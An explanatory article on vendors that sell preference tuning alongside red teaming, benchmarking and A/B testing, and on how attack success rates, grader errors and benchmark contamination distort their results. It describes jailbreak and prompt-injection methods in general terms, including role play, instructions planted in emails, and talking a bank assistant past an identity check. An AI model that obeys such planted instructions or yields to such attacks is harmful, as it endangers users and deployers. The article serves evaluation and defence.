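# Red teaming, benchmarking and A/B testing sold by the vendors that tune AI models: what they measure and who checks them

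## What preference tuning is and what its vendors sell

Preference tuning trains a language model further on judgements about which of two or more answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as tact, clarity or knowing when to refuse. Paid workers often make the judgements, and a sizeable industry supplies this work.

Many companies in that trade also test the resulting models. They sell red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave in ways it should not), benchmarking (scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks) and A/B testing (comparing two versions of a model). A tuning vendor is a company that supplies preference data for a client's model or runs the tuning itself, and bundled evaluation is the testing it sells alongside that work. A client who buys both has its model evaluated by a company that helped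 to produce it.

### From raw text to ranked answers

A pretrained model is a neural network that its developer has trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can do this for almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. Suppose a bank tries using one for customer support, and a customer types, "The same card payment shows twice. Have you charged me double?" The model may well continue with three more complaints instead of answering, because on the web one complaint often follows another.

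Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with examples. Staff at the bank or a vendor write good answers to typical questions, and training continues on those examples with the same next-token objective as before. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends the method for setting format and tone, and advises against it for tasks where quality is subjective.

Preference data fill that gap. The bank's assistant now answers questions, and it may give two different replies to the same one. Answer A reads: "One of these is probably a hold that the shop will release in a few days. If both still show on Friday, write back and I will open a dispute." Answer B reads: "Duplicate charges are usually temporary. Please wait." A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair.

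Raters often mark a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice between A and B before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If A and B both misstated the bank's deadline for disputes, the rater would still pick one, and training would go ahead.

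Lambert adds that the pairs work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A vendor's raters may therefore spend weeks working on a client's unreleased model, and the vendor may already be familiar with how it behaves before any formal test begins.

### The reward model, and tuning without one

A bank cannot put a rater behind every training step. The classic solution is a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r$. The developer trains it on the preference pairs so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

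$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater picks A. A lead of two points means 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the version that entered this round of training. Without it, the assistant can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. For example, if the bank's raters liked apologies, the assistant might apologise in every reply.

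Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Write $\pi(A)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and $\pi_0(A)$ for the probability that the starting model gave it. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]\right)$$

Training makes A more probable and B less probable than they were in the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how far this goes. Suppose training has already doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With $\beta = 1$, the $\sigma$ term is 0.8, and training now pushes the probabilities apart less strongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term is 0.53, still close to 0.5, so training keeps pushing. OpenAI allows values from 0 to 2 and warns that low ones can produce "unexpected or overly specialized outputs", which is a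 good reason to test a tuned model on more than the quality it was meant to gain.

OpenAI and Google both advise customers to run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first and DPO afterwards. The bank's assistant would be trained on answer A twice, first as an example to copy and then as the answer preferred over B.

### Raters and model judges

A rater is a person paid to judge or rank model answers. A model judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, usually against a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. Model judges are cheap and fast. Vendors sell grading by both raters and model judges.

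In an example in OpenAI's DPO guide, an imaginary company called Good Vibes Corp wants its support assistant to sound enthusiastic. GPT-4.1 mini, the model to be tuned, wrote both the cheerful and the curt answers in 500 synthetic preference pairs, and the guide's code set 50 of them aside for testing. The larger GPT-4.1 then scored the untuned GPT-4.1 mini's tone from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.525. This score is a fair measure of enthusiasm but not of good support. The rubric rewards emojis, exclamation marks, empathy and offers of help, and GPT-4.1 gets no reference answer, so a lively reply with the wrong delivery date could still earn a 4.

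Raters and model judges are used in both training and testing. Lambert describes applications that show a user two answers and ask which is better. Some developers train on the choice and others use it only to compare models, but the user cannot tell which from the screen. Appen, an Australian data company, wrote that its raters' judgements increasingly go "beyond post-hoc analysis" and into its clients' training loops.

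### Who sells what

Human-data firms such as Appen, Scale AI, Surge AI and Labelbox recruit, train and manage raters. In the typical purchase Lambert describes, the client and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first batches are mostly for calibration. A smaller contract costs around half a million dollars. Testing is a natural second product for these firms because it needs the same people and software. Labelbox's *Enterprise RLHF for large language models* offers preference data and human evaluation as one package. Scale AI sells test sets and red teaming to model developers, and promotes its targeted tests as a way to improve models through new training data.

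A single customer can use vendors for several of these roles. For Command, the language model of the Canadian developer Cohere, Scale AI supplied prompt-and-answer pairs and Appen supplied preference rankings. Invisible Technologies, another human-data firm, did both training and blind evaluation for a later version, Command A, and published an account whose title promotes both companies, *Cohere outperforms competitors in agentic enterprise tasks with Invisible evaluations*. These accounts all come from the sellers, and Lambert reports that some data companies have listed customers they never worked with. A vendor's page is therefore decent evidence of what it offers but poor evidence of how well the service works.

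Tuning platforms supply the software and computing power that clients use to tune models on their own data. Adaptive ML specializes in this. According to *How Adaptive is Bringing GenAI Alignment to the Enterprise*, published by its investor Index Ventures, the company's platform collects preference data for training from ordinary work, such as whether a bank employee accepts or discards a drafted reply. Motherbase's directory entry *Adaptive ML* lists A/B testing among the company's fields, alongside tuning and monitoring.

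The large model developers have also offered tuning, but that market has narrowed. Cohere deprecated its fine-tuning feature in September 2025. OpenAI closed its self-serve service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, shut out inactive customers in July, and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists three versions of GPT-4.1 for DPO, and OpenAI will retire two of them on 14 January 2027. A bank that tuned its assistant on either of those two will need to replace it and test the replacement.

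Google still sells tuning. Each customer project has a quota for at least one tuning job at a time, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the general release of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning reached Google Cloud's console as a preview in September. For preference tuning, the announcement *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* covers only two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

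Makers of testing tools sell software that the client runs against its own model. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a product from Adversa AI that continuously simulates attacks on a language model. Promptfoo is another such tool, and OpenAI now sends users of its own testing service there. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, that service became read-only in October 2026 and is due to shut down on 30 November. A company that sells only testing tools has no tuning work of its own to grade, but it still has to please its customers.

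### One vendor's catalogue

Appen sells the full range of tuning and testing services. It dates its history to 1996, trades on the Australian stock exchange and reports more than a million contributors in Appen's *From Lab to Real World*. Its services for language models fall mainly into two of its six service lines. Appen's *Frontier Model Alignment* covers the tuning services, and Appen's *Model Integrity & AI Evaluation* covers the testing services, for which the company calls itself an "independent auditor".

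| Service | What the client gets | Point in the model's life | Reader, named or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuning line** | | | |
| Reasoning traces | Step-by-step solutions by experts | Fine-tuning | Training team |
| Demonstrations | Model answers and dialogues | Supervised fine-tuning | Training team |
| Preference ranking | Experts' choices between answers, with reasons | Reward model training | Training team |
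| Red teaming | Hostile prompts, and answers rated for harm | Before release, then repeatedly | Safety training team, compliance staff |
| Rubric design | Scoring rules for the client's model | Throughout development | Evaluation team |
| Multilingual model judging | Rubric scores, with human checks | Throughout development | Evaluation team |
| **Testing line** | | | |
| Hallucination benchmarking | Counts of false or misattributed claims | Before and after release | Model team |
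| A/B testing | Win rates with confidence intervals | Choice of the final version | Research leads, product teams |
| Bias testing | Gaps between groups and languages, plus a design for repair data | Before and after release | Training team |
| Regulatory and ethics audits | A record of human checks | Before deployment | Regulators, corporate buyers |
| Monitoring | Repeated human ratings | After deployment | Product team |
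| Judge rubric design | Scoring rules and calibration data | When the client automates grading | Evaluation team |

The tuning line includes red teaming, although most buyers would think of it as a test. Rubrics appear in both lines. The model-judging service joined the tuning line in 2026. Appen's *Frontier Alignment* listed five services in April of that year, but not this one. Appen runs the service from end to end, and people check a weekly sample of the judge's scores and decide the cases that the system flags as uncertain.

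Appen's *A/B Production Arena Testing* is a side-by-side comparison in which paid raters see two answers to one prompt, without the models' names, and pick the better one. This differs from a live A/B test, in which real users receive one version or the other at random. Appen places its comparison last in a sequence, after hallucination benchmarking, automated metrics and model judges.

Benchmarking and red teaming are different kinds of testing. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves red teaming out of its guidance on automated evaluations, which it says largely measure how well a model performs set tasks. It describes red teaming as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. Appen sells custom work of both kinds. Its *LLM Evaluation* describes a project in which 40 experts wrote more than 100 question sets for a developer's benchmark, and another in which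 just over 50 people ranked more than 700,000 answers to refine a client's reward model.

Appen's *How Cohere Scaled Preference-Based Fine-Tuning for Enterprise LLMs* (2025) describes a tuning project in which 200 raters connected directly to Cohere's Command model, chose between pairs of its answers, gave reasons, and sometimes rewrote the winning answer. They logged 2,400 hours in twelve weeks, or about twelve hours each. Appen's *Rapid-Sprint LLM Evaluation & A/B Testing in Multiple Complex Domains* (2025) describes a client that came for testing. Raters compared three to six models in five-day sprints of 50,000 judgements, and Appen lists an "expansion into supervised fine-tuning and red teaming" among the results. Because an evaluation can lead to a tuning contract, as it did here, a vendor has an ordinary commercial reason to find faults that it can also offer to fix.

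### Tests for improvement and tests for assurance

Suppose red teamers discover that a caller can talk the bank's assistant into explaining how to get past an identity check. The tuning team wants that prompt immediately so it can write or buy training examples based on it, and the next version will probably refuse. This is a test for improvement. The people who read the results can change the model, so every failure the test finds is useful to them.

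The bank's regulator and a company thinking of buying the assistant cannot change the model. They have to decide whether to rely on it, so they need to know how the finished version handles attempts it hasn't been trained on. A test for assurance therefore needs new prompts, a fixed version of the model, and a full report, flattering or not, from someone with little to gain from the result.

Most routine testing around tuning is meant to improve the model. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide describes a loop of writing tests, tuning the model, running the tests, adjusting the data and repeating. After several rounds, the tests have influenced the model even if no test question entered the training data. A tutorial by Google's engineers, announced in *Gemini Tuning updates*, applies evaluation earlier, using a tool to score the preference pairs and filter out weak ones before DPO begins. None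 of this is improper, but it means that a good final score on the same tests partly reflects the effort that went into passing them.

According to Appen's *Adversarial Red Teaming Data*, red teaming combined with audit support yields both training data for safety and evidence for compliance, "addressing two requirements with a single coordinated programme". This could plausibly save effort, since the same experts can write prompts for both purposes. But once a model has been trained on a prompt, a regulator can no longer use that prompt to test how the model handles something new, and Appen does not explain there how it would keep the training and compliance prompts separate.

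## Red teaming as a service: what an attack success rate means

A red-teaming engagement gives the client a collection of prompts that made its model misbehave and, usually, the percentage of the time such prompts worked. The prompts are useful however the testers found them, because each one shows a fault that somebody can try to fix. The percentage is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the vendor's choices, and a client who doesn't know those choices can't tell a good result from a bad one.

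### An engagement from start to finish

Red teaming starts with a list of harms. Appen first defines which kinds of harm are in scope. Scale AI lists six risks: misinformation, unqualified advice, bias, privacy, cyberattacks and dangerous substances. A bank's list would be more specific, and might include helping someone get past an identity check or disclosing another customer's balance. TELUS Digital, another data vendor, combines harms with types of attack and types of user, including users who break a policy unintentionally. Testers mostly look for what is on the list, so a model can pass and still have a serious fault that nobody thought to include.

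Next the vendor recruits testers. Scale AI advertises thousands of them, and Appen offers specialists in healthcare, law and finance. Their skills vary, as *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) points out, so two teams could attack the same model and report quite different results. Their resilience varies too. Testers who spend the day provoking a model into racist abuse have to read it, and repeated exposure to such material has harmed content moderators.

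The testers then write adversarial prompts. Common approaches include role play, persuasion, and distracting the model with irrelevant material. If the bank's assistant reads emails or web pages, testers also try prompt injection, planting instructions in that material for the assistant to follow. Appen recommends writing new prompts because developers have often trained their models on the public collections. It also sells a ready-made collection, *English (United States) Adversarial prompts for LLM red teaming*, which contains 1,000 prompts from an earlier study, each labeled for whether it drew a harmful answer. Any developer can buy that set and train on it, so a client should ask whether the prompts in its own test are new.

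Mistakes in running the prompts make many results impossible to interpret. The testers need to attack the tuned model, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and record its exact version, its settings and any filters around it. They also need to log the failed attempts. Without them, the vendor can't calculate a success rate and can only report that it found, say, 40 problems.

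Raters or model judges grade the answers. Appen's raters mark how severe the harm is, which policy the answer breaks, and how urgently the client should fix it. A useful report gives the bank the prompts that worked, the counts behind every percentage, and the rules the graders followed.

Finally, the findings go back into training, where Appen's harm ratings serve as labelled data for safety fine-tuning. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) already reports attacks on four kinds of model, two of which relied on data from red teaming another of the four. Appen tells clients that red teaming is "not a one-time audit" and sells it as a continuing programme whose prompt libraries change with the model. This is sound advice, since every update can open new weaknesses, but Appen also benefits from the recurring contract.

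### How it differs from a penetration test, a benchmark and an audit

Many companies already buy penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into their software. Red teaming takes a similar approach, but the faults behave differently. A missing password check lets an attacker in every time until a programmer adds the check, whereas a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Further training usually makes compliance rarer without ruling it out. Red teamers also look for harm that involves no break-in, such as dangerous financial advice to a sincere customer. The two jobs overlap when a model can take actions. For example, a bank has a security hole if a planted email can make its assistant move money.

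A safety benchmark uses fixed prompts, but a red teamer tries something else when a model refuses, so two models rarely face quite the same attacks. A vendor that runs the same set of prompts on several models has turned its red teaming into a benchmark. The scores are then easier to compare, but testers can no longer follow up on what a particular model does.

An audit checks whether an organisation meets a standard. Red-team results can be part of the evidence, but an auditor would also want to know who chose which harms to test, who graded the answers, and what the organisation did about the faults.

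### What the rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that a grader counts as having produced a forbidden answer:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that the grader counts as successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls the attack success rate a standard metric across the field. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft ask when two such rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the kind of prompt, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. If one team measures a drug by two-year survival and another measures a rival drug by three-year survival, the results don't show which drug is better. They argue that red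 teamers routinely make this kind of mistake.

A single alarming answer in red teaming proves that the model can produce it, so testers who want only that proof don't need an attack success rate. The rate becomes a problem when someone uses it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a round of tuning worked.

### The prompts behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Yet the jailbreaks had their highest success rate in this category, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model should answer permitted questions, so most of that 80% is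 weak evidence of danger.

A very low rate needs the same care. Suppose a vendor runs 726 prompts against the bank's assistant and finds no failures at all. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, and the usual upper bound is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{726} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{726} \approx 0.4\%$$

So the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.4%. At that rate, 10,000 hostile prompts would produce around 40 failures. The bound covers only prompts with similar harms, languages and levels of skill, and it assumes that each prompt provides separate evidence. If the 726 prompts were 363 ideas in two versions each, the cautious bound would be 3/363, or about 0.8%.

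### One attempt or a hundred

Most models add some randomness to their answers, so the same prompt can fail once and work later. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1% and 100 attempts, this comes to 63%. A vendor could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try. If the tries are independent, an attacker who repeats a prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same average could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do, in which case repeating a prompt doesn't help. A vendor can tell these cases apart only by running each prompt several times and recording its results separately.

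Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same version of Meta's Llama 2, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, an attack with only a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once 98% of the time. The researchers also put each of the 160 requests mentioned above, undisguised, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison scored 88%, though with a different grader, so it may have added little to what repetition alone achieves.

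The gap also appears among real attackers. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges hosted by their company, Dreadnode. Under 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on.

If the bank is worried about confused customers, who ask once, it should ask for the success rate on a single attempt. A fraudster can keep trying, so the bank needs the rate over many attempts, or over five if it locks the account after five refusals.

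### Graders make mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds good, and a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
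| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The vendor reports 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flagged answers are false alarms. Harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are real failures. When the true rate is high, the grader understates it instead. If the model failed 60% of the time, the vendor would report 56% using the same grader.

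Someone who knows the grader's error rates can undo the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here the formula gives $(0.067 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.02$, which is the true rate. But the vendor has to estimate the error rates by having people grade a sample of the same answers, and for rare failures the estimates must be very precise. If the specificity is 97%, the reported 6.7% implies a true rate of 4.3%. If it is 93%, the formula gives a negative number. With a sample of 200 harmless answers, the specificity is uncertain by about plus or minus three percentage points, so the vendor could not use the correction to distinguish a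 nearly perfect model from one with a true rate of several percent.

Adversarial answers are also unusually hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by a team from Munich and Montréal, describes attacks on four open-weight models that produced 6,642 answers flagged as harmful by one model judge. Human labellers, many of them hired through Labelbox, found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other model judges did little better than chance. These results overstate how often judges err in an ordinary test, because the team left out every answer the first judge had passed, including all the obvious refusals. But the flagged answers are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate.

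False alarms also build up with repetition. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. After 100 independent attempts at a request, the chance of at least one flag is over 99%, so a vendor who counts any flag as a success would report that nearly every attack worked. In one comparison in the Munich and Montréal data, an attack that relied on many repeated tries had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

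A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge grades both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured failure rates are still 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. This matters for tuning because a tuned model often writes in a different style from its starting model. A vendor that grades both with one judge could report an improvement in safety when only the judge's errors have changed.

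A grader that misses failures also makes the result of zero failures in 726 prompts less reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns in a set of working AI agents. If the grader caught one failure in five, the upper bound on the true failure rate would rise from 0.4% to about 2%. If nobody has checked how many failures the grader catches, a score of zero sets no upper bound on the true rate.

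### Appen's two studies

Appen has published more detail about its red teaming than most vendors have. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) describes a study in which 26 experienced testers wrote 726 prompts. These formed 363 pairs, each with a text-only prompt and a prompt combining text with an image, both using the same strategy. The testers sought help with illegal activity in 334 prompts, unethical behaviour in 256 and disinformation in 136, and role play was their most common approach. In May and June 2025 they sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, which produced 2,904 answers.

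Seventeen annotators rated the answers from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful". They did not know which model had written each answer, and Appen excluded annotators' ratings of answers to their own prompts. There were 47,408 ratings, about 16 per answer, which is a lot by the standards of the field. Pixtral 12B had the highest attack success rate, about 62%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the lowest, between 10% and 11%. Overall, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often than prompts with images (35% against 31%), although prompts with images succeeded more often against Qwen.

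In the counts Ford and colleagues published, Pixtral's 62% attack success rate is the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". Their definition of the rate is different, roughly the proportion of prompts that drew at least one harmful response. An answer that splits the raters evenly therefore counts as half a success. A rating of "mildly harmful", which the scale describes as minor and negligible, counts as much as "extremely harmful".

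In February 2026 Appen reported a second round, with the same 726 prompts and the four models' successors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Twelve annotators gave 34,848 new ratings. Appen's headline was "alignment drift", because the success rate had risen for the GPT and Claude families and fallen for the other two. The published counts also allow a stricter measure, which leaves out the "mildly harmful" ratings:

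| Earlier model → successor | Any harm | At least moderate harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

On the stricter measure, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o. It appeared to do worse overall only because "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14%, while ratings of "very" or "extremely" harmful fell from 9% to 5%. A buyer who saw only the success rate would have concluded that GPT-5 was more dangerous, although it was probably the safer model for a buyer worried about serious harm. For Claude, both the success rate and the stricter measure went up.

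Refusals may explain part of this. Annotators flagged generic refusals separately, and these made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o but less than 1% for GPT-5. The newer model engaged with almost everything, usually harmlessly, which gave raters more text that they could find mildly objectionable. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, an Appen web page that promotes the first study, attributes Claude Sonnet 3.5's resistance largely to its refusing more often, but in the same table only 13% of its ratings were flagged as generic refusals. Perhaps Claude tended to explain its refusals and annotators did not count those as generic, but Appen doesn't say so.

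Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In the first study it was 0.80 overall and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the second paper it ranged from 0.94 for GPT-4o to 0.28 for GPT-5, with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Appen's new figure for Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also 0.28. Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all ratings fall in one category. Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by this, was 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for both Claude models. Together, the two measures suggest that raters agreed these models' answers were mostly near the harmless end but often disagreed about which were slightly worse. Across all the models, raters disagreed most often between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, which is where Appen drew the line between a failed attack and a successful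 one.

The raters changed as well. Appen's statistical analysis lists 29 raters across both rounds, the sum of the two panels of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody served on both. A stricter second panel could have raised the rates for all the newer models. That alone could not explain why rates rose for two model families and fell for two others, but shifts of seven or eight points are small enough for it to matter. Having the second panel rerate a few hundred of the old answers would have shown whether it was stricter, with little extra work.

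### Old prompts and new models

One benefit of reusing a prompt set is that easier or harder prompts can't explain a change in the score. If the graders are also comparable, a rise in failures is good evidence that the newer model handles those requests worse, and a vendor can use the set to check whether an update has brought back old faults.

A fall in the attack success rate is much harder to interpret. The model may have become safer in general, or its developer may have trained it on similar prompts, or on the same ones. Appen has put sample prompts from its studies on GitHub. The prompts also suit the models they were written for. In the first round, testers could revise and resend a prompt when a model refused, so the final set partly reflects what worked in mid-2025. Nobody adapted the prompts to the weaknesses of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

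OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new attacks on GPT-5.6. The old attacks, which people had written for a 2025 public competition, all failed, although the grader mistakenly counted one as a success. Anyone who tested GPT-5.6 with only those attacks would have reported a perfect score. The new attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by playing against other models that were learning to resist them. In the same kind of scenario, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

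An attacker with a different style might succeed more than 4% of the time, because GPT-5.6 had trained against attacks from GPT-Red, although OpenAI kept these scenarios out of the training. But the test left out the safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would stop some attacks.

### People and machines as attackers

Paying people to write fresh prompts is expensive, which is a large part of the appeal of automation. Wallace and colleagues tested automated attackers on the competition's scenarios, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. They found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. They add that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The competition fixed the scenarios and goals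 in advance, so human testers got no credit for thinking of a harm that nobody had listed.

Automation was also more successful in the Dreadnode data, where users who automated at least some of their attempts succeeded on 69.5% of challenges and those who worked by hand succeeded on 47.6%. But users chose their own methods, and Mulla and colleagues classed any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the number of attempts, or from the skill of people who know how to script attacks. People working by hand were sometimes faster on challenges that called for creative reasoning.

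*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons to distrust simple comparisons of human and automated attacks. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and automated attempts cost so little that a program can make far more of them. The more dangerous attacker may therefore have a low success rate per attempt. If a vendor offers the bank both kinds of testing, the bank should ask for separate results, each with the number of attempts, the hours of work and the cost of finding each fault.

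## Benchmarking as a service: public, private and made-to-order tests

A benchmark has fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so two models' scores are easy to compare, provided nobody has prepared either model for the test. A vendor can run a client's model on an existing benchmark or write a new one for that client, and the risk of such preparation differs between the two.

### From questions to a percentage

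GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a simple example. It has about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, each with one correct number as its answer. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard way to run it. The model reads five solved examples and then the question, and a program compares the last number in its reply with the correct answer. The score is the percentage of replies that match.

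Changing any of these steps can change the score. Zhang and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which later ranked models on a similar set of problems but had people, rather than a program, pick out each final answer. Scale Labs' *Math*, the company's page for that ranking, reports that every score rose. Claude 3 Opus gained a lot, though its arithmetic was no better, because the program had often failed to find the answer in its chatty responses.

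Settings matter even more when a model's task is long. SWE-Bench Pro, another Scale AI benchmark, tests how well models fix bugs and add features in real software. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives GPT-5 a score of 23.3% in the text and 41.8% in the ranking. Some runs had a cost limit and at most 50 turns, while others had no cost limit and 250 turns, which probably explains much of the gap. If a vendor compares a client's model with a published score, the client should ask whether the settings were the same.

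The final step is averaging. For a score $p$ on $n$ items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When Scale AI launched its arithmetic ranking, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.19% and GPT-4 Turbo Preview scored 95.10%. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) called Claude's position an "undisputed first place". The scores correspond to 1,147 and 1,146 correct answers out of 1,205, a difference of one, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points.

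### Who can see, repeat and tune towards a test

| Benchmark | Who can see the items | Who can repeat the test | Who can tune towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone with access to the model | Any developer |
| Private | The owner, and developers whose servers receive the questions | The owner | The owner, and developers who keep or imitate the questions |
| Made-to-order | The vendor, and the client if the contract provides for it | The vendor, and the client if it holds the items | The vendor and the client's own tuning team |

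Outsiders can check a public benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes rerunning the public part of that benchmark with the same set-up for every model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the same 731 tasks, which found about 30% broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about one person's audit of 100 of the tasks, also reports that many tests were too lenient.

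SWE-Bench Pro has another 276 tasks, taken from the code of 18 start-ups, that Scale AI keeps private. Scale AI describes one process for building all the tasks, so the private ones may well have similar faults, but outsiders can't inspect them.

Public tests risk contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 coding tasks, comes from public software projects that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a task's ID.

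Contamination is usually much harder to establish than this. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews the main methods. Searching the training data for copied passages misses paraphrases and requires access to the data, which most developers don't publish. Some methods look for text that a model predicts suspiciously well, but in fair trials on large training sets they do barely better than chance. A benchmark's author can plant marker strings in the files and later check whether models have memorized them, but has to plant them before publication.

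### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a public test

Another approach is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. A model that does much worse on the new questions has probably benefited from some exposure to the old ones. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K. Scale AI's annotators looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the original one. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

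The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the team checked this. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was slightly easier, if anything. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication, did about equally well on both.

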